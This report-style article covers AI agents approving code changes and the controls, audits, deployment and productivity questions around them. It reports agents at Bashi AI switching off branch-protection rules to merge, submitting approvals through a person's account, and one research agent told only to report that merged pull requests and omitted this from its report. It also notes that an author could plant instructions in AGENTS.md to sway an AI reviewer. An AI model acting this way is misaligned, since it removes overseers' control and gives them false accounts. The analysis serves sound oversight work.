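A reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it carefully and learned from it, since most routine changes are probably fine and leave little to add. Adams and colleagues note that review also encourages authors to keep up their standards, because they know their coworkers will look at the change. Removing the review requirement could slowly weaken that habit, and a short trial would not detect the decline.

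The other half of Vercel's reviews did produce comments, so the best argument for its policy is that reviewers have limited time and do more good on risky changes, not that routine review is useless.

### Whether auditors require a second person

Vercel says it remained compliant throughout with SOC 2, a standard auditors use to assess how service companies protect customers' data. Kacee Taylor, its head of governance, risk and compliance, helped design the risk levels and co-wrote the article. The company argues that such standards require it to authorize, document, test and approve changes through a consistent process that auditors can inspect, but do not specifically require another engineer to read each change.

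Under mandatory review, 52% of approvals had no documentation. The classifier now records a reason for every label, which improves the record, but a reason for calling a change low-risk is not evidence that the change works. Whether an approval record proves that a person made a decision is a separate problem.

Other companies have been more cautious. *How auto-approving low-risk PRs with AI cut our lead time by 74%* (Stark, 2026) describes a policy at Ona, which sells coding agents. An agent can approve a low-risk change, but a person always merges it, and Ona treats that merge as the approval for SOC 2. *Review is the bottleneck now* (North, 2026) describes a similar rule at Rewind, a data backup company, where a person must merge any change that an agent or other bot wrote. Intercom, which makes customer service software, consulted its auditors before expanding its system. In the first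 four weeks of the wider rollout, 497 of its changes went from writing to production without human involvement.

### Later trials with the same weakness

Vercel made the policy permanent in this repository and planned to extend it to others, but it does not appear to have published later results. Other companies have reported similar schemes. Bates's *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* describes one at Customer.io, a messaging company, that judges a change's complexity and risk before considering its tests, since good tests make a complex change safer but not simpler.

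| Source | Company | Automatic approvals | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom | Intercom | Over 19% of pull requests | No reverts in a pilot of just over 100 |
| Bates | Customer.io | More than 500 in three months | No production incidents |
| Stark | Ona | Changes that meet six criteria | No figures for reverts or incidents |
| North | Rewind | About 40% in the first two weeks | No reverts or incidents |
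| Adams and colleagues | Meta | 331,720 merged changes | Reverts at 1/3 and incidents at 1/50 of the rate for other changes |

The companies disagree about what makes a change risky. Ona requires human review for any change of 1,000 lines or more. North argues that length is almost useless for judging risk, since a 12-line database change can lock a huge table and take the product down, while 3,000 lines of regenerated code may be harmless. At Rewind, AI reviewers report faults and ordinary code turns their reports into a decision, which makes the decision easier to test and explain to an auditor.

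None of these reports fairly compares changes merged with and without human review. Intercom's pilot was too small to rule out a revert rate of 3%. Intercom reports that it reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes and 5.39% of human-written ones, but this compares who wrote the code, not who approved it. Agents write over 93% of the company's pull requests, so people may be left with the hardest work, which could explain their higher revert rate.

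Meta's sample is large enough to measure rare harm, but RADAR accepts only changes that seem safe. One of its filters is a model that predicts which changes will cause incidents. By default, a change written by a person qualifies only if it is among the least risky 5%. Such changes should cause fewer incidents whether or not anyone reviews them, so the low rates show that Meta sorts changes well but don't show whether review would have prevented more incidents. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that changes were not assigned at random, and that engineers may fix some faults without declaring an incident. RADAR has handled as many as 25,000 changes a day, so within days Meta could collect a random sample as large as Vercel would need, if its engineers were willing to review 12,000 changes.

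The method is spreading without such an experiment. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that an approval from GitHub's AI reviewer can count toward the number a repository requires. Automatic approval is off by default, and administrators can choose which files it may cover, so a team can start with its documentation. PyTorch (2026), an open-source machine learning project, planned in May to build its own version of RADAR, called GreenLight. By November, GreenLight was approving pull requests from the project's maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). On November 24, Anthropic released a beta of Claude Ship, which KBY Technologies' *Claude Ship* describes as able to review, fix and, with a team's permission, approve pull requests.

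## What approval records at Bashi AI could not show

At Bashi AI, a startup in London, agents approved changes through the technical lead's GitHub account, so GitHub recorded each approval as the lead's own. Vercel's agent, by contrast, approves low-risk changes openly.

Adam Manji, Bashi AI's technical lead, describes the problem in *Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of the 786 pull requests the company merged between July 21 and October 16, 2026. Bashi AI's software reads borrowers' financial documents and drafts credit memos for analysts. Prospective clients wanted to know how the company protects these confidential documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. An auditor might ask who approved any given change, whether tests ran first and whether the change bypassed the usual process.

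The engineering team consists of Manji and two software engineers. Agents were involved in about 657 of the pull requests, or 84%. Of these, 229 carried an explicit agent marker. Manji inferred that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from the lead's account, where agents opened nearly every pull request. Saved transcripts of agent sessions confirmed agent involvement in 330 of the 342 that Manji could check.

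### Why a shared account undermines separation of duties

Separation of duties means that nobody can complete a sensitive task alone. In software, it usually means that one person writes a change and another approves it, so a colleague has a chance to stop a careless or dishonest engineer. SOC 2 does not require this, but Bashi AI chose to present approvals by a second person as its evidence of control.

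GitHub enforces the rule by comparing accounts, which works only if each account stands for one person. Bashi AI's agents had no accounts of their own. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once, including one that reviewed colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another that ran the merges. All of these sessions used Manji's login, which could also change the branch protection rules. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

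Suppose an engineer's agent writes a change and opens a pull request from the engineer's account. One of Manji's sessions then reads the code and approves it from Manji's account. GitHub records a change by one person and an approval by another, even if neither of them has looked at the code.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, most of whom said they initially trust AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones. It concludes that reviewers want credible validation and a clearly accountable person. When people share an account, the person recorded as accountable may know nothing about the change.

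### Checking the exact revision merged

Manji used GitHub's records to check whether each merge had an approval from someone other than the author and a successful run of the required test. Both had to come before the merge and apply to the code as it stood after the pull request's last commit. Otherwise, someone could get a harmless version approved and then change it before merging.

In plain terms, the check works like this:

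```
for each merged pull request:
    final = the last revision before the merge

    approved = an account other than the author
               approved "final" before the merge,
               and that approval still stood

    run = the latest run of the required test on "final"
          that started before the merge

    tested = "run" exists, succeeded
             and finished before the merge

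    valid = approved and tested
```

In one typical case, an engineer's account opened a pull request with 922 changed lines and agent markers on its commits. A script updated the branch from main, which created a new revision. A second account approved that revision, the test passed on it, and Manji's account merged it 0.7 minutes later, so the merge was valid.

Pull request 1344 failed the check. It was one of eight that agents had built to restyle the product. The eight formed a stack, in which each pull request builds on the branch of the one below, and only the lowest was due to merge directly into main. On October 14, an engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15. A minute later, the merging agent ran one command that merged the upper seven from the top down in 58 seconds. Each merge added a commit to the pull request below, so the engineer's approval of that pull request applied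 to an outdated revision.

| | Typical merge into main | Pull request 1344 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by another account | On the final revision | On an earlier revision |
| Required test | Passed on the final revision before the merge | Started at 17:27:29 |
| Merge | 0.7 minutes after these steps | 17:16:56 |
| Result | Valid | Not valid |

Six of the seven merges failed in this way. Their tests all passed later, and Bashi AI had not broken its rule, which covered only main and the production branch. When the combined change of 1,325 lines reached the lowest pull request, GitHub canceled the earlier approval because the code had changed. The engineer approved the pull request again, and the test passed before the merge into main.

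SLSA's *Source*, part of a security standard for producing software, treats an approval as valid only for a particular context, such as one branch. By that standard, only the engineer's last approval, and not the earlier ones in the stack, could have covered the merge into main. The record does not show whether the engineer read all 1,325 lines for that approval or relied on the earlier reviews.

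### 71 approvals with an unknown decision-maker

Bashi AI kept branch protection on from October 3. Between then and October 16, all 263 merges into main, excluding those by a bot that updates dependencies, passed Manji's check. This is expected, because branch protection blocks merges that do not meet the same two conditions. The check is more useful for finding merges made on unprotected branches or while protection was off.

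The approvals behind the 263 merges came from these accounts:

| Approving account | Account that opened the pull request | Merges |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | Manji's | 185 |
| An engineer's | The other engineer's | 7 |
| Manji's, through an agent session | An engineer's | 71 |

For 71 merges (27%), the only valid approval was submitted by an agent session through Manji's account. In 57 of those merges, the change itself also carried agent markers.

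Manji made some of the 71 approval decisions personally and had a session submit the approval, but left others to sessions instructed to review the code critically. Manji kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now tell how many of the 71 changes a person decided to accept.

Some of the other 192 approvals may not have been human decisions either. The transcripts came only from Manji's machine, so they cannot show whether agents submitted any of the engineers' approvals. Claude Code also deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so none remained from before September 14.

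Bashi AI is one small company, but the same uncertainty affects larger studies. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) examined 29,585 pull requests from public repositories, most of them from mid-2025. They classified an account as an agent or bot if it had GitHub's "Bot" label or a word such as "bot" or "claude" in its name. These accounts performed only 0.24% of the merges. An agent that used an ordinary personal account would count as a person, so the true share could be higher.

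Merge records can also understate human review. In 33 of the 54 merges by bots, a person had reviewed the change first and the bot only carried out the merge. Chung and Hassan also point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look identical in their data. Counting reviews can mislead too, because agents may have done the reviewing. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026), most AI-generated pull requests had no review, and agents dominated the reviews of the rest.

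### Agents that could suspend the rules

Bashi AI's team began working under the approval rule on September 28, but 18 of its 59 merges over the next five days failed the check. Most failed because someone or something had suspended the rule. On September 29, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. The next day, the company recorded an emergency change to fix security problems. Scripts then began removing the rule for administrators before each merge and restoring it afterwards.

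Agent sessions made all the protection changes found in the transcripts. The login that let a session approve a change also let it switch off the requirement for approval. Some of these exceptions may have been justified. The team later approved 13 of the 17 affected changes to main and production, but it never approved the other four.

SLSA requires an organization to show that a control has applied continuously. If someone adds code to main while the control is off, the continuous period has to start again. By this standard, Bashi AI had less than two weeks of continuous enforcement when the study ended.

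On October 1, a different fault caused the script that merged pull requests to record four as having passed their tests when they had not. After someone reran a failed job, the script read a combined status for the pull request instead of the result of the required test on its final revision. Branch protection would normally have stopped these merges, but it was off at the time. The team corrected the script to check that specific test.

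Written instructions did not reliably restrain the agents. In August, Manji's team started a research agent and told it to report without taking any action. It merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent did not mention these actions in its report, so the team found out from a routine query.

The team turned such corrections into standing rules for later sessions. Of 45 corrections written between September 21 and October 8, software fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 existed only as text that an agent might not receive or follow. Hooks like those in Anthropic's playbook might be able to enforce some of them. A model helped classify the 45 corrections, and nobody independently repeated the classification.

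### What an approval meant to the reviewers

To learn what the records left out, Manji asked both engineers how they review agents' work. They rated their agreement with three statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | First engineer | Second engineer |
|---|---|---|
| I read and understand every changed line | 3 | 4 |
| Reviewing agents' work takes as much effort as reviewing a colleague's | 3 | 4 |
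| I know whether a colleague or an agent prepared the pull request | 2 | 3 |

The first engineer uses agents to read the changes, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings and the exact text of the review before deciding whether to post it. This engineer's approval means that a person validated the findings and accepted the change, but not that anyone read every line. This check catches false alarms but not faults the agents missed.

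Both engineers said review helped most when they compared a change with something outside the code. The first engineer ran a test that had passed in CI five more times, and it failed three times. The author fixed it before the merge. The second found it useful to try boundary values, the smallest and largest inputs the code should accept. Reading only the changed lines "like a model would" added little.

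Reapproving a change after a routine update also added little, and the first engineer said it took almost no effort. GitHub canceled 106 approvals after September 28 because the code had since changed. In 29 of these cases, the latest commit had only brought in recent work from main. Retesting the combined code can find a conflict, but a second approval of unchanged work may be a formality. Requiring evidence for the exact revision therefore has a drawback, especially if it trains people to approve without reading.

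The first engineer also approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition". In each case, the precondition was a fix to prevent a wrong figure from passing as valid. GitHub recorded both as ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged the changes without the fixes. The engineer later opened a separate pull request for one of the fixes.

GitHub cannot enforce a condition that exists only in the text of an approval, so a reviewer who wants changes should request them and approve once the author has made them. This would also separate the judgment that the team wants the change from the judgment that this version is ready, which the engineer's approvals combined. *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) proposes making these decisions separately for contributions from outside a project. The proposal is conceptual, with a pilot on seven past pull requests, so it does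 not show whether the extra step would save reviewers time.

The engineers' answers are useful examples, but they come from only two people, and Manji is their manager. Manji told them that the study might quote them without their names, which offers little anonymity in such a small team. They may have been reluctant to criticize the process or admit how little they read.

### Remedies that Bashi AI has yet to test

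Manji's main proposal is to record who made a decision as well as which account submitted it. Agents would have their own accounts, and only approvals from people would count.

Even with separate accounts, the repository needs a rule about whose approval counts, because the GitHub permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. For example, the rule can require a code owner's approval, with only people listed as code owners. Anthropic's playbook gives similar advice. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes another option, requiring approval from a named team for certain files. That team would have to include only people.

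Neither rule helps if an agent can still use a person's login. For the same reason, a note saying "approved by Manji" is weak evidence if an agent could have written it. The decision has to come through a channel that agents cannot use.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Status when the study was written |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agent accounts, human code owners and protection settings that only people can change | An agent can approve as a person or suspend the rules | Planned before the audit |
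| Approval of the latest push by someone other than the person or agent that made it | An approver can add unreviewed code | Planned before the audit |
| A session identifier in every review and merge message | Nobody can tell which session acted | Planned before the audit |
| A decision on which branches need the full rules | Stacked changes can merge on outdated approvals | Planned before the audit |
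| Merge scripts that read the required test on the final revision | A failed test can appear to have passed | In place |
| A scheduled check of past merges | Gaps in enforcement can go unnoticed | Run once, for the study |
| A log of every protection change, with its author and reason | Nobody can reconstruct past settings | Proposed |
| Regular questions to reviewers about what they read | Approval records do not show what a reviewer did | Proposed |

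Three days after the study period ended, agents were still using Manji's account. Of the corrections, the company had tested only the one to the merge script in regular use, and the others may be harder than they look. For example, Manji's account sometimes made the latest update to a branch and also approved it, and Manji had not tested whether GitHub's rule about the latest push would reject those approvals.

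Platform logs can help if agents have their own identities. GitHub's *Enterprise AI Controls & agent control plane now generally available* (2026) says that audit logs for large organizations mark actions by agents and name the person each agent is acting for. These logs may still fail to mark an agent's actions if it runs ordinary commands with a person's login, because GitHub would have no obvious way to tell the agent from the person. Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organization's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct earlier settings from transcripts and a change log that agents had helped write.

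The human review work might be manageable. At 15 minutes each, the 71 changes would have taken Manji about 18 hours to review over two weeks. That is a lot for one person with other duties, but a company could reduce it by letting agents openly approve the safest changes, as Vercel does.

No auditor has yet judged Bashi AI's evidence. Manji expects the audit to concentrate on changes that reached production, as 43 of the 71 had by October 16. The company plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in its system description, because an auditor would otherwise probably assume they were Manji's own.

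### When GitHub counts an AI approval

The AI approvals that GitHub introduced in September 2026 are clearer than the arrangement at Bashi AI because the AI reviewer, Copilot, gives them from its own account. GitHub also cancels such an approval if someone adds a commit, so Copilot has to review the new version.

Once a team enables approvals from Copilot, branch protection treats them like a teammate's. A report that every change had one approval would then no longer show that a second person had approved each one, even if nobody shared an account. The team would need to count approvals by people and by Copilot separately.

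Copilot also reads its instructions from the branch under review. GitHub explains that this lets a team test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets a pull request's author change the instructions Copilot uses to review it. An agent might add a line to AGENTS.md saying that missing input checks are intentional. A team can reduce this risk by requiring a person to approve changes to instruction files and leaving those files off the list of files Copilot may approve.

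GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* says that when Copilot writes a pull request, the approval of the person who requested the work does not count, so someone else has to approve it. This prevents one person from using an agent to get around separation of duties. But GitHub (2026) announced in August that Copilot can review pull requests by bots, including its own coding agent. GitHub's guide to these reviews mentions no exception that would stop Copilot's approval from counting on its own work. A team that enables Copilot's approvals should test this case, because its rules might reject the requester's approval but accept the agent's.

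Copilot would not count as the second reviewer under SLSA's highest level for source code, which requires two people to agree to each change. An organization can make an exception for a "trusted robot", such as a bot that updates dependencies, but only if no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. Copilot might not qualify if the author of a change can also edit Copilot's instructions.

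## How Honeycomb and Anthropic release changes at high volume

An approval record like Bashi AI's can show who accepted a change, but not how the change affects users once it is live. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring production systems, has published a two-part account of how it releases and monitors a growing number of agent-written changes. The account recommends the kind of product Honeycomb sells, but the company is open about what got worse.

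According to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*, the company merged about 30 pull requests into its main repository on a peak weekday in early 2025 and about 74 in April 2026. Peaks usually fall on Wednesdays, when engineers have no meetings. Weekdays averaged 47.9 merges in April and 41.9 in June, excluding those by routine bots. Fong-Jones and Murphey (2026) say in the summary of a talk planned for December 2026 that the peak has held steady since April.

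The sharpest rise followed the release of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Between January and March, monthly Claude Code users rose only from 59 to 64, but sessions per user rose from 21 to 70. Honeycomb attributes this to engineers no longer supervising every step. It also hired engineers, invested in internal tools and moved people to newer projects, and it says it cannot separate these causes. Agents also took over some work people would have done anyway. Merges with no sign of AI fell from more than 400 a month in 2025 to 211 in four weeks of June.

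### Faster tests, hourly releases and feature flags

A 15-minute CI run is tolerable after an hour of coding, but it takes three times as long as an agent's five-minute edit. Honeycomb's *AI Amplifies Your Existing Practices* describes an investment in CI that halved build times in late March 2026, while the number of builds a day roughly doubled. Agents read the results through an ordinary command-line tool, following instructions in skill files, and fix many of their own build failures.

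Merged changes go out on an hourly "deploy train". On a typical workday, 12 to 14 trains carry about 70 pull requests, five or six per train, and engineers revert one to three of those pull requests. If a release is faulty, the next train can carry the fix within the hour, which limits how long the fault lasts. But every customer receives each release at once, so the hourly schedule doesn't limit how many people a fault affects.

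Honeycomb limits how many people a fault affects by using feature flags, which are settings that turn part of a program on or off without a new release. If one of the five changes on a train causes a fault, an engineer can switch it off and leave the other four running. Agents can put their own changes behind flags, so this precaution takes little effort.

One to three reverts would be 2.4% to 7.1% of June's daily average of 42 changes, compared with Vercel's usual 1.7%. The rate would be 1.4% to 4.3% on a day with 70 changes, which is close to the peak. Honeycomb aims to merge at least a quarter of pull requests without human review by the end of 2026, while keeping the share of changes that fail below 3%. When it wrote its two-part account, it was not yet approving any automatically.

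One review shows why Honeycomb still wants people involved in code review. An AI reviewer reported a "high-severity race condition", a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, in a cache. Ian Wilkes, an engineer, replied that the cache stored only directory names, so the fault could not occur. Without his reply, the code's author might have added unnecessary defenses.

For monitoring, Honeycomb sets service level objectives, which are measurable targets such as a maximum response time. It recommends adding one for cost in AI products. Its customer Intercom had a cost target for each interaction with Fin, Intercom's AI customer service product, and discovered wasteful requests about three months before its finance staff would have. After an incident, Honeycomb's engineers add what they learned to CLAUDE.md, a skill or the AI reviewer's rules, which are mostly advisory controls.

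### Incidents rose with the number of changes

| | 2024 average | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents per quarter | 18.5 | 32 | 53 |
| Incidents, relative to 2024 | 1 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Merged pull requests, relative to baseline | 1 | About 2.5 | About 2.5 |
| Incidents per pull request, relative to baseline | 1 | About 0.7 | About 1.1 |

Honeycomb concludes that incidents grow roughly in line with the number of changes. That fits the two quarters combined, but incidents rose by two-thirds from the first quarter to the second while merges stayed roughly flat. If incidents were independent, a difference that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, so something other than volume may have contributed, such as larger changes or tired reviewers.

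Honeycomb reports no "spectacular" failure caused by AI, such as a deleted database. It credits limited access, separation between components, human review, deploy trains and flags. It now focuses on making each incident easy to contain instead of reducing the number of incidents. But it gives no figures for the severity or length of incidents, so outsiders can't tell whether it is succeeding.

Honeycomb also publishes no figures for money or staff hours, but it says the extra incidents put real strain on the teams handling them and that burnout is a risk. If each incident took ten hours of staff time (an invented figure), the second quarter would have required about 345 more hours than an average quarter in 2024. Honeycomb lists keeping this workload sustainable as a goal and notes that it already needs correcting.

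### How many requests reveal a doubled error rate

A feature flag can be on for some users and off for others, so a team can release a change gradually. The team sends 1% of traffic to the new version and compares its error rate with the old version's. It then either expands the release, perhaps to 10%, then 50%, then 100%, or switches the new version off.

Suppose 0.1% of requests to the county library's website normally fail, and a new release raises this to 0.2%. In 1,000 requests, the old version would produce one failure on average and the new one two. These are hard to tell apart, and the faulty release has a 14% chance of producing no failures. In 10,000 requests, the expected numbers are 10 and 20. The table shows what happens if the team rolls back whenever failures reach a set limit.

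| Requests to the new version | Failures that trigger a rollback | Chance of rolling back a healthy release | Chance of catching the doubled error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% | 14% |
| 5,000 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 10,000 | 16 | 5% | 84% |

So the team needs about 10,000 requests, provided it already knows the old error rate well. If it has to measure the old rate on a second group of the same size, the standard formula for a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection gives the number for each group:

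7.85 × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) / (0.002 − 0.001)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 23,500

A site that handles 100 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the new version needs 2.8 hours to send it 10,000 requests. On Honeycomb's schedule, two more release trains would leave in that time. A small library's site with 10 requests a second would need 28 hours, so it might have to start with 20% of its traffic to reach 10,000 requests in 83 minutes.

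By then, the faulty release would have caused about 10 extra failures. If everyone had received it from the start, it would have handled 1,000,000 requests in the same period and caused about 1,000 extra failures.

These figures assume that requests fail independently. One borrower who reloads a broken page 16 times could alone trigger a rollback, so the team should also count the people affected. It should compare the two versions over the same hours. If 13 releases a day each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the team would roll back about two healthy releases every three days. A higher limit would prevent most of these rollbacks, but the team would need more requests to catch the same fault.

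Error rates also don't reveal when software runs without errors but does the wrong thing. When the library's reservation feature told a borrower to collect a book that was still in another town, every request succeeded. To notice that fault, the team would have to count something closer to the feature's purpose, such as borrowers who arrive and find no book.

### Anthropic's 30,000 merges and when to test them

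*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's merges rose from an average of about 2,500 a day in May to over 30,000 a day in September. Willison (2026), in a post with the same title, reproduces the company's chart, which shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on September 9, so the 30,000 figure seems to describe the busiest day, not a normal one. Anthropic also replaced pull requests with a new review system during the summer, so a change in September may be smaller than one in May.

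Anthropic says its bottleneck is now infrastructure designed for the pace of human work, namely source control (such as Git), builds and CI. Its CI jobs fetch a working copy of the code about 25 million times a day. A compressed copy takes up more than 25 GB, so downloading all of it each time would create more than 600 million GB of traffic a day.

A team of seven at Anthropic built a replacement for Git called Scion, and the company finished moving to it within five months. Git normally gives each machine its own copy of a repository and its history. Scion does more of the work on central servers and uses shared caches, so each machine stores less. InfoQ's *How Anthropic Redesigned Source Control for AI-Driven Development* (2026) notes the drawback that engineers can no longer work offline. A failure of the central service could also stop far more work at once.

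Even with faster access to code, test results at this volume can be out of date by the time the tests finish. At 30,000 merges a day, a change joins the main branch every 2.9 seconds, so if the full tests take ten minutes, about 208 other changes arrive while they run.

A company could instead run only quick checks before each merge and run the full tests between merging and deployment. If it tested the latest main branch every ten minutes, it would need 144 full runs a day instead of 30,000. Each run would also test the combined changes that users will receive, so it could reveal changes that work separately but not together.

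When a run fails, any of about 208 changes may be responsible. The company can test the version halfway through the batch to see which half contains the fault, then repeat this within that half. If only one change is faulty, this takes up to eight more runs. Until someone removes the fault, agents may start new work from broken code. If one change in 200 breaks a test, about 65% of batches will contain at least one fault, and the company often won't have a version it can deploy. If the quick checks reduce the rate to one change in 2,000, only about 10% of batches will fail.

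When tests run after the merge, a passing result no longer belongs to one pull request, so the company has to record which revision it tested, which changes that revision added and whether it passed. The deployment system should block any revision that has not passed. The company also needs to know how long faults stay in the main branch and which quick check could have caught them, or it cannot tell whether testing after the merge is working less well as the volume of changes grows.

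### Changes to Claude Code that still need an owner

Human review is also hard to sustain at this pace. In a July 2026 interview, Cat Wu and Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team explained where they still require it (Willison, 2026, *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*).

| Part of the product | Who reviews a change |
|---|---|
| The core of Claude Code | AI reviewer and a code owner, who reads every critical change |
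| The system prompt, the standing instructions sent to the model | AI reviewer and a code owner, who must approve |
| The "outer layers" of the product | Increasingly the AI reviewer alone |

It makes sense to have a human approve changes to the system prompt because, like edits to CLAUDE.md, they can affect every later session. Wu says the team uses a large set of evals for system prompt changes but still lacks complete confidence in them.

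The team took more than six months to reach this division. At first, people reviewed every change. The team removed that requirement for particular files once the AI reviewer was, in Wu's words, "catching 100% of the issues there". That figure can only cover issues that somebody knew about. When a change causes an incident, the team improves the AI reviewer and adds the change to an eval set, so that later versions of the reviewer must catch it too. The set is little help in judging whether the reviewer would catch kinds of fault that have not yet caused an incident.

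New features also reach Anthropic's employees before customers. The team releases a feature more widely only if enough employees use it and keep using it. This gradual release can reveal that nobody wants a feature, which error rates don't show. But Anthropic's employees are unusually skilled users with similar equipment, so they may never encounter a fault that affects a customer with an old laptop.

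### From a failed request back to the task

When a release fails, the team needs to find the change responsible and the reason for it. This requires connecting the production telemetry to the agent trace, so each record must include an identifier from the one before it.

Each agent session stores its task number, and the merged change stores the session number. The build system writes the code revision into the finished program. When the program handles a request, it adds the release number and the state of any feature flags to the request trace. Honeycomb also labels parts of its request traces with the pull request and agent session that produced the code.

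Suppose a borrower complains about driving to the library for a book that was not there. An engineer finds the request that sent the email and follows the identifiers back:

```
request     sent the email; release 214; flag "reserve-email" on
release     214, built from revision 9f3c, with five new changes
change      881, which added the reservation emails
session     52, which wrote change 881
task        340: "Email the next borrower when a book is returned"
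```

The code did what the task asked, but the word "returned" in the task was wrong, so the engineer should correct the task and add a test in which the book has to travel between libraries. The engineer might have concluded from the production telemetry alone that the email program was working properly, and nobody would have had a reason to investigate if they had seen only the agent trace.

These links break easily. When Honeycomb tried to count its agent-written changes, it found 245 pull requests that had lost their agent markers when GitHub combined several commits into one at the merge. It recovered the markers of another 117 pull requests with deleted branches. Storing the identifiers in a separate release database would prevent this loss, since merging would not rewrite the database. METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps, so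 a team should also check that its traces cover every agent.

The identifiers show which release was running when a request failed, but an earlier release may have introduced the fault. Engineers then have to find the failing code and look up when it last changed.

### A fault from July that appeared in November

On November 12, 2026, Microsoft's email service and many of its other online products failed for customers in 74 countries. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. In a preliminary report, Microsoft traced the failure to an update from July, according to Constantin's *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026). The update had passed its load tests, which check how software handles heavy traffic, and had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

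The update was for gateway servers, which pass traffic between users and Microsoft's services. It contained a fault that made parts of a Windows process wait for each other under heavy load, until the server ran out of memory and processing capacity. The fault was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, but the load tests had mostly used weaker ones.

Microsoft (2026), in its final report of November 20, lists three conditions that together exposed the fault:

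- Planned maintenance had reduced capacity. The preliminary report had instead blamed an unrelated problem for the loss of nearly 14% of it.
- Traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, had moved to the same gateways.
- North American traffic was at its daily peak.

Microsoft says the servers should have handled all three at once. Instead, when one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, which then failed in the same way. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

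A gradual release in July would probably not have caught this, however many requests the team had counted. The 10,000 requests in the library example are enough to detect a fault that affects requests at random, but not one that occurs only under conditions missing from the test. A load test on the newer machines, with some servers switched off, would have had a better chance of catching it.

The fault was also harder to undo because it was old. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that the company's normal rollback, gradual release and feature flags could not quickly reverse a change made months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behavior. Honeycomb's promise to recover within the hour also depends on someone noticing a fault soon after release and knowing which change to remove.

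Microsoft said on November 13 that the outage was "not related to cyber or AI / agents", according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. That statement came before either report, but the later explanations give no reason to doubt it. The same delay could occur with agent-written code. Claude Code keeps transcripts for only 30 days, so a team investigating a fault three months later would have the code but not the record of how the agent wrote and tested it. The team could preserve much of that evidence by keeping the task, the test results, and the session with a link to it for as long as the code is in use.

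## Whether 718 firms finished more work with coding agents

A company like Honeycomb can count its own merges, but it cannot tell what would have happened without agents. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted agents at different times. The August 2026 version covers 718 firms and found that after adoption, engineers wrote about 30% more lines of code but did not resolve significantly more tasks. A November revision with five more months of data found a 13.7% rise in resolved tasks, a result of borderline statistical significance.

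### How Chen and Stratton compared firms

The data come from Jellyfish, which sells software that analyzes engineering teams' work. The August version uses about 300 million events from 700,000 workers between January 2021 and March 2026. The events include code changes on GitHub, tasks in Jira, meetings, and the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for confidential information. Stripe helped fund the research through a fellowship.

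Chen and Stratton distinguish assistants, which suggest code as an engineer works, from agents, which can complete longer tasks with less supervision. They measure adoption by firm, so their results average heavy users of agents with colleagues who never use them. The effect on heavy users is probably larger than that average.

The study uses a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time between firms that adopt agents at different times. Suppose firm A adopts agents in June and firm B adopts them the following January. Between spring and autumn, A's weekly code output rises from 100 units to 150, while B's rises from 100 to 120. The estimated effect of agents is the difference between the two increases, or 30 units. The study combines many such comparisons.

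This works only if A and B would have followed similar paths without agents. Chen and Stratton argue that this is plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilots delay adoption by different amounts at different firms, for reasons that have little to do with growth.

### More code and slower reviews

The study measures finished work by resolved Jira issues and completed epics. An issue is usually a single task, and a firm resolves it once its code is in production. An epic is a whole feature or project. Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the results of the November revision. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026), an AI-written summary, gives the August review figures.

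| After firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 718 | 655 |
| Last month of data | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Resolved issues | No significant change | +13.7%, borderline |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |

Agents may still have had some effect on finished work. The August estimates were slightly positive, and Chen and Stratton could rule out only an increase of more than 12%. A 12% gain would be valuable to most companies, though far smaller than the rise in code.

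The November estimate is just above that limit. Agents improved during the added months, firms had longer to adjust, and the sample changed, so any of these could explain the difference. 山下 (2026) reports in *ITエンジニア雇用、2031年に最大76%減の試算 鍵は「AIのコードレビュー能力」 655社を米ハーバード大が分析* that the new figures describe firms 12 months after adoption, when completed epics were up 18.0%. Agents probably now increase finished work, but by at most about half as much as they increase the number of pull requests.

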